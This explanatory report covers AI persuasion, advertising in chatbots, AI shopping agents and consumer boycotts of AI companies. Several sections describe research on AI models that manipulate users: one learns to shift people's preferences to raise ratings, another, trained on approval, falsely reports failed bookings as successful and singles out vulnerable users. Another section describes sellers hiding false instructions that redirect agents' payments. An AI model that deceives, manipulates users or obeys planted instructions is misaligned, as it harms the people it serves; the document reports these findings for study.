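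The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but these results suggest that people would benefit more from knowing what the chatbot is trying to do.

The readers in the bookshop knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and most still chose one of them. They may have cared less about who influenced their choice of novel than people care about who influences their politics. They also saw only a general warning, not the instructions themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such disclosures, and that companies could describe their aims misleadingly.

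### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. That is less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although many of them see no advertisements.

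ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to infer what a person wants from several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. If so, the advertisements are closer to the bookshop chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, which had little effect, than to the one that argued for those books.

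OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer format, "Sponsored Agents", which is closer to the persuasive chatbot. Clicking on an advertisement opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. People choose to enter these conversations and can tell who is paying. But more than half of the bookshop's readers chose a sponsored book even with a warning and labels.

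There is little public evidence on how many extra sales ChatGPT's advertisements produce. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on the advertisements over 28 days. That figure may include sales to people who would have bought anyway, as happened with eBay's search advertisements.

Users may not welcome more advertising in AI answers. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% found ads in AI answers unacceptable and only 4.2% found them acceptable. The survey was small, and it took place in April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads.

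### How a system could learn to change people

Researchers told the AI systems in these experiments to persuade people, but a system could also learn to change what people want without anyone telling it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed, and that a system whose actions can change those preferences can get a better score by doing so.

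In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, though this outcome might have horrified her when she asked for help.

Suppose an assistant's training rewards it for high ratings from a woman who likes to cook. If it suggests recipes, she rates it 6 each week, for a total of 12 over two weeks. If it spends the first week pointing out how shabby her kitchen is, she rates it 3. But by the second week she badly wants new pans, and she rates it 10 for finding some, which brings the total to 13.

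Recipes in both weeks: 6 + 6 = 12

Shabby kitchen, then new pans: 3 + 10 = 13

If the training counted only the current week, it would favour recipes, which score 6 against 3, but adding up both weeks favours making her unhappy with her kitchen. The assistant doesn't need to intend or understand this. By her original tastes the pans deserved only a 2, so that plan would have scored 5 instead of 13. Like the man with the old coat, she has paid to get rid of a dissatisfaction that the seller caused.

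Carroll and colleagues write the total that such a system maximises as

Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ)

in slightly simplified notation. Here aₜ is what the system does at time t, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that time, including her preferences. R is how she rates the action in that state of mind. The system can raise the total through aₜ, by doing what she wants, or through θₜ, by changing what she wants. They argue that recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time are maximising something close to this.

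One remedy is to reward only short-term results. This would protect the cook, but Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create incentives for other kinds of unwanted influence. Another remedy is to replace θₜ with θ₀, which means judging everything by the preferences people had at the start. Designers might try this in McAllester's economy. It would also protect the cook, but it could trap people in preferences they would have been better off leaving behind. For example, a therapy chatbot might encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when he signed up.

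Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining an AI system's goal when people's preferences change. Each one either risked influencing people in ways they might not want or was so cautious that the system's best option was often to do nothing.

The length of time a reward covers also matters for advertising. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. A system rewarded for each click has little incentive to change what someone will want next year, but it would have much more if it were rewarded for a customer's total spending over ten years.

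### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model to win users' approval would make it manipulative. They took a small model that had already had safety training and trained it further to win approval from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, the model tried to book a trip but the booking system failed. Users disliked being told about the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In another, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward such answers, it learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filters reduced the problem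 in some tests, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

In the task most like the kitchen example, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the model's later replies higher, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, though they think a model might find the few real users who would react that way.

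The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how well the manipulation would work on people. It also did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

### Rival persuaders

Persuasion might matter less if every seller had an equally persuasive AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and a small coffee roaster might benefit similarly. But they point out that the companies that build the systems could decide what their models can be used to promote.

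Competition may also be missing where the choice takes place. The same model that promoted the sponsored books also described the alternatives, so nobody made the case for the alternatives. A shopper could ask a second assistant if she thought to do so. Even then, like the two competing coffee roasters, both assistants would encourage her to buy something if they earned money from sales.

Shoppers also have a simpler defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a request of roughly twenty words was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve AI models. The request asked for a table, which makes it harder for a model to describe one product warmly and skip over the rest. The study also recommends price-comparison services and teaching people how AI systems work, but it identifies a kind of case where neither would help and users would have to rely on the model's safety training.

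Scepticism can protect people only if they know when to be sceptical. In the bookshop study, 22.3% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot was persuading openly, and 14.6% did when it was hiding its aim. Most of those who noticed could also say which books it was promoting. Because most readers didn't suspect bias in the first place, having outside auditors compare a chatbot's answers over time may do more good than asking users to be careful.

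### AI that helps people think

A good assistant could make people's choices more their own by helping them work out what they want and find products they would otherwise miss, and by warning them about misleading claims. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The average effect was somewhat larger than that of the open conversation about basic income in their own study.

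Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, so AI's ability to persuade can make people better or worse informed. People were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the outcome depends heavily on how a company instructs and trains its system. A company that earns more from sales than from user subscriptions has less reason to build an assistant that advises users to buy nothing.

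AI may also be better at weakening people's attachments than at creating new ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that talking to AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that it could make them more confident. If the same were true of shopping, AI might weaken loyalty to familiar brands, which would help a new roaster with better coffee. The study covered subjects such as housing and immigration, so nobody knows whether the effect extends to shopping.

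### Years with the same assistant

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of a conversation disappeared within months. But people may talk to an assistant every day, and if each conversation left a small effect behind, these could add up to a large one. Velez and colleagues found some evidence against this. The participants most likely to hear covert arguments heard more than twice as many as the least likely, but were no more persuaded. This evidence is limited, because even the participants most likely to hear covert arguments heard fewer than two on average.

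No study has followed people who used a persuasive assistant for years, or children who grew up with one. The Americans who kept their brand tastes after moving to another state had learned those tastes from many sources. A child whose toys, lessons and shopping all came with advice from one company's AI might have far fewer. A before-and-after survey might find no change in that child's preferences, because the AI would have helped form them from the start.

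The experiments also leave out most of what people do with money. They measured which book people took or how much of £1 they gave away, but not whether AI made people save less, borrow more or buy things they later regretted. None of the experiments had every seller using persuasive AI at once, as sellers in an AI-run economy presumably would.

An AI company could run part of the missing experiment by giving a random group of users an assistant with no commercial aims for many years, then comparing their wants and purchases with those of other users. Facebook did something similar with advertisements. But outside researchers can't do this without the company's help, and a company that found it was changing what people want could use that finding to make money.

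## Who is choosing when an AI agent does the shopping?

In the bookshop experiment, readers still made the final choice, however hard the chatbot pushed a book. An AI shopping agent, which searches, chooses or pays on a person's behalf, can take over that choice. A seller who can influence the agent doesn't need to persuade the person.

### From a request to a payment

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a quiet coffee machine for up to $150. The agent first has to work out what she wants. She may not mention that the machine must fit under a shelf, because she hasn't thought of it. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, people can't fully state their preferences, and agents can misread the ones they do state. Both problems matter more when a buyer cares about many things at once. Selling a house, which is mostly about price and speed, should therefore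 be easier to delegate than buying one.

The agent can then search for machines only in shops that let it in. To rank them, it has to decide how much extra noise she would accept to save $20, which she never told it. If it negotiates, it may reveal that she would pay $150, and the seller then has little reason to accept $120. To pay, it needs access to her money and perhaps to much else. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) predicts that agents' makers will find it harder to get shoppers to share their passwords, inboxes and payment details than to download an app.

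If each of these five steps went right 90% of the time, the whole purchase would go right only 59% of the time. In a test this autumn, the payments company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

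### How much agents buy now

Most people who shop with AI still do the buying themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits from people who clicked a link in an AI service to reach a US retail site rose 91% in a year, and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, 2026).

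*美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, draws on data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter and estimates that agents place 0.4% of online orders. Both estimates are very low, but this one is about 25 times as high as the previous one, probably because they cover different shops or define agents differently.

The use of AI shopping agents is growing fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders as in last year's peak season. Those orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Trust is growing more slowly. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

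A few companies already dominate shopping by AI agents. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse, which Meta launched in September, placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter tracked in Black Friday week. The week before, Grok and ChatGPT placed most of the orders that Muse didn't.

### Why agents could make consumers stronger

The "Coasean" in the title of Shahidi and colleagues' paper refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets shape how people organise production. These include the costs of finding sellers, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Agents could do much of this work for almost nothing.

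Suppose a shop charges $12 for coffee that another shop sells for $10. Few people would spend ten minutes comparing prices to save $2, so the first shop keeps its customers. If an agent can check hundreds of shops in seconds, the first shop has to cut its price or sell better coffee. A new roaster would also find it easier to win customers, as long as the agents don't habitually favor certain roasters.

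People also tire of bargaining, whereas an agent can negotiate with many sellers at once for months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. Agents would also make it easier to switch providers. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, gives the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer to avoid explaining her finances again to a new one, which an agent could do for her.

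Agents might also resist sellers' tricks. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from these mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to choose better contracts and ignore advertising that contains no information. Firms would then earn more by making what people want than by persuading people to want their products, which would reverse the process that worried Galbraith. There are early signs of this. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to online advertisements aimed at people.

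Agents could help with a weakness in McAllester's economy, where shoppers can't bid for a good until someone guesses that they want it. Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to make detailed, unscripted requests to businesses that now offer only a basic contact form. If a firm received thousands of requests for something nobody sold, it would know without guessing that shoppers wanted it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this case. It simulated a market in which AI agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched the request, two of the models came very close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Customers whose agents used Claude Sonnet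 4 were 65% worse off with 100 search results than with three.

Many economists expected the internet to make prices so easy to compare that every shop would charge nearly the same for the same product, but prices still vary widely. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Prices can also rise when agents find products that suit shoppers better, because a shopper who has found exactly the right coffee machine is less likely to reject it for costing $20 more.

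### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that people bring to every shop and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent may have better information about the shop's stock, but it may also favour the products that earn the shop most, and the shop has no reason to make it mention cheaper competitors. Walmart says that people who use its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer, but this may only mean that bigger spenders are more likely to use it.

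An agent that the woman brings with her also belongs to a company. Shahidi and colleagues think some companies will give agents away and pay for them with advertising, as search engines do. Meta already earns most of its money from advertising, though this doesn't show that Muse favours advertisers.

Such favouritism could be hard to spot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies the questions an agent asks as well as the answers it gives. For example, if an agent asks the woman which flavour of coffee capsule she likes, it has already steered her away from machines that use beans.

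Shops also use lawsuits, terms of service and technical barriers to keep out other companies' agents. They have a fair complaint, because agents use their servers and product data without looking at the advertisements that help pay for them. But keeping agents out also protects shops from price comparisons.

Some shops set their own terms for agents' access. Walmart's customers can use Muse through the company's Agent Gateway, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). A company that controls access could later change which agents it admits and what it shows them. For now, agents place more than 80% of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages.

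Rothschild and colleagues describe two ways this could develop. In an open "web of agents", any agent could deal with any business. In "agentic walled gardens", a few companies would decide which businesses their agents could reach, and businesses would very likely pay for a higher ranking. The woman could still refuse a bad coffee machine in a walled garden, but she couldn't take her money to a seller that her agent never mentioned.

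### How models choose between products

An agent may also choose badly even when nobody has paid it to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, then asked three models to buy one product for a typical person.

They used the results to estimate a score, U, for each product, which adds up the effects of its position, price, rating and labels. The chance that the model buys product j is

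P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Claude Sonnet 4 is nearly six times as likely to buy a product in the second column of the top row as an identical one in the bottom right corner. The top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and the second column adds 0.557, while the bottom right corner adds nothing. The difference is 1.781, and exp(1.781) is about 5.9.

If position didn't matter, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. The table shows the chances calculated from Allouah and colleagues' estimates.

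| Model | Favourite position | Chance there | Chance in its least favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | 6% |

Telling the models to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. Product choices also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing one fitness watch 45% of the time and the other two choosing it about 25%. People favour the top of a page too, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show that agents choose worse than people.

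In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the order in which offers arrived mattered even more. Agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good offers, but the researchers suspect that the agents weren't comparing offers at all. A coffee roaster selling to such agents would gain more by answering quickly than by improving the coffee.

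Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have biases too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, several released in 2026, on nearly 5,000 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, and let them search the real web. Every model favoured some websites over others, even when the items met the same requirements.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When a typical model picked only one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but only 2% of the time if the sites were swapped. In the two model families where the researchers could compare generations, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

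### Selling to a model

Sellers can learn what influences a model's choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked seven models to choose between two equivalent products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sentence to one description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time.

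For six of the wordings tested, the price increase needed to cancel out their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. This difference was hidden when prices were equal, because each wording then won at least 95% of the time. For a $100 coffee machine, one sentence could be worth from $1.60 to $21.40 to the seller. A sales figure is useful information if it is true, but the models had no way to check. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

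Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chances of being chosen by an AI agent from 10% to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised them to between 20% and 43%. It may therefore be easier for the platform that awards the badges to influence agents than for advertisers to do so openly.

They also had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying model, without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 22 percentage points. A seller could try thousands of descriptions on a copy of the agent before choosing one, which no advertiser could do with a human shopper.

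Some sellers may cheat. In the simulated market, businesses hid false instructions to customers' agents in the descriptions of what they sold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick the researchers tried, but the false instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating business. More capable agents may protect people from crude tricks like these but still be swayed by a well-chosen sentence in a seller's description.

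### When many agents make the same mistake

Economists know little about markets in which agents do the buying. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that agents' choices will never match people's preferences perfectly, and ask how this affects prices. Prices can still reflect what people want if each shopper is a tiny part of the market and agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but may not if agents tend to err in the same direction.

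Shopping agents can make fewer mistakes and still give producers worse information about what people want, if the mistakes favour one product. Suppose 500 people want light-roast coffee and 500 want dark. If agents buy the wrong coffee for a random fifth of each group, 200 people are disappointed, but the roaster still sells 500 bags of each. If the agents instead favour light roast, and buy it for a fifth of the people who want dark, only 100 people are disappointed. But the roaster then sells 600 bags of light and 400 of dark, and has reason to make too much light and too little dark.

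These people still have some control, though. If 100 of them switch from light to dark, sales of dark roast rise from 400 bags to 480, so the roaster still sees most of the change. A bias that changes is more disruptive. If an update made the agents lean towards dark roast instead by the same amount, sales of light would fall from 600 bags to 400 although nobody's tastes had changed. Allouah and colleagues saw something similar when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and its purchases shifted substantially between products.

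Competition between agents may not solve this, because models share many preferences. All 12 models that Song and colleagues tested favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target, a similar shop. If developers train future models on agents' past choices, these preferences could get stronger.

Demand might become less uniform in other ways. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, no model bought certain brands of stapler, but the models were shopping for an imaginary typical person. An agent that knew the woman well might find her an obscure coffee machine that she would never have found on her own. How uniform demand becomes will depend partly on how much people tell their agents, and many people may say only "buy me a stapler".

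Hadfield and Koh list many things economists still don't know about AI agents, including whether they have stable preferences and how they revise their beliefs. Imperfect agents might even help consumers. In one model Hadfield and Koh cite, agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave people better off overall.

Nobody knows who would win when buyers' agents bargain with sellers' agents. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, and there is evidence that this happened at German petrol stations. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites experiments in which some agents negotiated much worse than others and some overspent. If better agents need more computing power, richer people, who already have more to spend, could also get better deals.

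### What safeguards could do

Estate agents and lawyers have a legal duty to put their clients first, and may not take secret payments from the other side. A law could impose the same duty of loyalty on companies that provide AI shopping agents. Someone would first have to be answerable for each AI agent, so Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent to a person or company. But they note that the law rarely holds people liable for unforeseeable behaviour, and AI agents are often unpredictable.

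A duty of loyalty would work best against a company that takes money to favour a seller. It would help less with a model that favours Walmart for reasons nobody intended, where simple technical fixes might help more. Song and colleagues reduced their models' preferences by giving the models missing product information, or by telling them not to rely on assumptions about a website.

Companies could also be required to disclose who pays them. A warning and labels did little to help readers in the bookshop, and a person who leaves the shopping to an agent may never see a label. Disclosure might still help regulators and journalists. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each model that shows how strongly it responds to position, price and badges. Auditors could then check whether an update had changed what millions of people buy.

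If people had a right to use their own agent in any shop, they could leave an agent that served them badly, and shops couldn't force them to use the shop's agent instead. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require companies' systems to work together, but leave open whether agents' makers should pay shops for access. The right would protect people better from one company's bias than from biases that all the leading models share.

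People can also insist on approving purchases. OpenAI's new Wallet lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, and Bansal and colleagues think people should keep control of high-stakes purchases. Approval would prevent expensive mistakes, but the woman would see only the coffee machine the agent chose, not the ones it rejected. The agent could show her three machines from different shops, though comparing them would take some of the time she had hoped to save.

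A spending limit would also let the agent buy small things without asking, and small purchases such as coffee and bread direct production as much as large ones do. If she stops enjoying a coffee but doesn't think to tell the agent, it will keep ordering a bag every week, and the roaster will keep producing that coffee for her.

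## Can customers discipline the companies that run AI?

People sometimes stop buying a product they like because they object to how the company behaves. If enough customers did this to an AI company, their spending would act as an oversight channel, a way for people to learn what a system is doing, signal that it is wrong, and get it stopped or corrected.

Customer discipline works well on a café that starts using stale beans. Customers can taste the difference, and the owner can guess from the half-full cups they left why they stopped coming. If 10 of her 50 regulars leave, she loses about a fifth of her income, and she can buy fresh beans before anyone is harmed much.

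Suppose an AI company halves the time it spends on safety tests. Its chatbot writes emails as well as ever, so customers don't notice. If some of them find out and leave, the company may think they left because of its prices, or it may have enough money from investors to ignore the loss. By then, the chatbot may already have done harm that nobody can undo.

Customers can discipline the café because they can see its conduct, the café can tell from lost sales what was wrong, the loss is large enough to matter, and it comes in time to stop the harm. These conditions might not hold for the AI company.

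### How often boycotts work

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) studied 177 companies that activists boycotted between 1990 and 2005. When newspapers first reported a boycott, the company's share price fell by an average of 0.46% more than market movements would have predicted. The average is only just distinguishable from zero because the results varied widely between companies. Some companies may have gained. King suggests that a boycott can draw investors' attention to cost-cutting that activists dislike but investors approve of.

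About a quarter of the boycotts King studied won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its budget for minority businesses by 35%. But King counted only boycotts covered by at least one of five national newspapers. Boycotts that no newspaper covered probably succeed much less often.

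Boycotts seem to have worked more through bad publicity than through lost sales. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* In his data, companies whose share price fell were more likely to give in, but this difference nearly vanished once he took media coverage into account. An earlier study by King and the sociologist Sarah Soule covered 28 years of protests against companies and found that share prices fell by 0.4–1.0%. BYU News reports that the amount of newspaper coverage made a difference, but the number of protesters did not. Journalists may prefer to cover campaigns that already look likely to win, so coverage may have less effect than these studies suggest.

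A company that fears bad publicity can also improve its image instead of its conduct. *Keeping Up Appearances* finds that boycotted companies increase their socially responsible activities to protect their image. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 over the television programmes it sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. An AI company could similarly pay for a well-publicised children's safety programme without changing its own testing.

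### What shoppers say and what they buy

Many people say in surveys that they care how companies behave, but their purchases often don't change when a company behaves badly. Dube, Lee and Wang, in *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?*, tracked store visits after bad news about a retailer's environmental or social record. The average effect was close to zero, partly because shoppers disagreed. Visits fell modestly and recovered within six weeks in the counties that cared most about such issues, and rose in the counties that cared least. The data covered more than 500 companies, and a store often lost less than one visit a day, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026).

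*On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where Their Mouths Are* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) suggests some reasons why shoppers don't spend in line with their stated views. They may never hear the news about a company's conduct, or may not want to pay more or travel further because of it. They would also have to keep up with thousands of incidents a year.

Other researchers find stronger reactions. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) used barcode records and found that bad environmental or social news significantly reduced demand. Chicago Booth describes research in which sales were still falling six months after a scandal. The results may differ partly because some studies tracked product purchases and others tracked store visits, and changing shampoo is easier than changing supermarket. But *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance* also used store visits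 and found that the fall was permanent, so researchers have not settled how long the effect lasts. Even a permanent effect could be too small for a company to care about.

### Bud Light and Tesla

A few boycotts do cost companies a great deal. In April 2023, conservatives called for a boycott of Bud Light because the beer brand had worked with a transgender influencer, Dylan Mulvaney, on a social media post. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales over the next three months were 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years, and 32% lower by the end of the year. Shops and bars had started giving the beer less space, so people with no objection to it also bought less. The company put the managers responsible for the campaign on leave.

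Most boycotts that Liaukonyte had studied before the Bud Light boycott faded within two or three weeks, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023). Bud Light was unusually easy to give up because other light beers taste almost the same. The food company Goya, by contrast, gained sales when it was boycotted in 2020 after its chief executive praised President Trump. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* reports that purchases by Trump's supporters far exceeded the sales lost to the boycott.

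Tesla's losses may have been larger than Bud Light's. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties. Tesla sales in Democratic counties had been rising relative to those in Republican counties until October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, completed his purchase of Twitter. The trend then reversed, and buyers in Democratic counties turned to other electric and hybrid cars. The study estimates that without Musk's political activities, Tesla would have sold 1 to 1.26 million more cars in the US between October 2022 and April 2025, on top of the roughly 1.5 million it did sell.

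These figures imply that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold about a million cars a year, roughly 50% more than in its best year. Industry analysts doubted this, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), though Gillingham said that Tesla could have made that many. The method assumes that Democrats' and Republicans' preferences for Teslas over other electric and hybrid cars would have changed in the same way if not for Musk's politics. They did before October 2022, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to.

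Tesla also had ageing models and new competitors, so its managers couldn't tell from sales alone how much harm Musk had done. Economists needed five years of monthly data from every county to estimate it. Polls were a much quicker guide. In polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's investors pleaded with Musk early in 2025 to spend less time working for the government. He left in May, but the law limited his temporary post to 130 days a year anyway. That November, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to about $1 trillion. So Musk kept his job, and one of the most expensive consumer revolts on record did not clearly change the conduct that customers objected to.

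### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic?

孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half from consumers and half from businesses. Business revenue had doubled in three months, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. These figures imply that consumers supplied about 62% of revenue in the second quarter, so their share fell by about 12 percentage points even though they spent more.

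Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it. The rest have no payment to withhold, although OpenAI earns a little from showing some of them advertisements.

OpenAI also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so it spent about $21 billion. Consumers covered about a quarter of that, and all customers together covered less than half. Investors and the company's savings had to cover the rest. In November OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

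Investors can protect a company from a loss of sales, but they can also magnify its effect. OpenAI's valuation is about 25 times its yearly revenue of $50 billion, because investors expect that revenue to grow. If they kept to the same ratio, a consumer campaign that cut yearly revenue by $1 billion would take $25 billion off the company's value. This gives consumers some extra leverage, though they would have less if investors expected future revenue to come from automated firms.

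Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter. The two totals are not comparable, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), because Anthropic counts sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic depends more on businesses than OpenAI does, and they supplied about 80% of its revenue in late 2025. If that share held, consumers paid Anthropic about $3.4 billion in the quarter.

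Anthropic held $131 billion before its shares went on sale in November (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That would replace all its consumer revenue for more than nine years, although the company has also committed about $800 billion to computing. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

### QuitGPT

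The largest test so far of consumers' power over an AI company began in late February 2026. OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models on classified networks, hours after Anthropic turned down a similar deal. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that strike without human oversight. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT and suggested alternatives, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to Euronews (2026).

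IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% above their usual level. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store.

The number of subscribers OpenAI lost is unknown. QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that this figure included people who only shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. The campaign later counted 2.5 million pledges, equal to less than 0.3% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

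If all 2.5 million people who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, or about 2% of its second-quarter revenue. If only 8.5% had been paying, the same share as among all users, it would have lost about $13 million. In the third quarter OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users, almost nine times the number of pledges. It might have gained more without the campaign, but there is no sign of lasting damage.

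OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the deal, and it went ahead. But in early March he said that the company had rushed it and would add wording to the contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans. Some of OpenAI's employees had also objected, so the new wording can't be attributed to the cancellations alone. The outcome resembles what King found, in that a burst of bad publicity led to a limited concession when little revenue was lost.

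The campaign did better than most on one of the four tests, since OpenAI could hardly mistake why people were leaving. But people could see only that a contract existed. They can't see how the military uses the models on a classified network, so they wouldn't know to object if it broke the terms. They also heard about the deal only after OpenAI had agreed to it.

The Trump administration, also a customer, said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused the contract. Thousands of new subscribers rewarded Anthropic for the same decision, but one government can spend as much as millions of subscribers and can also discourage other companies from buying.

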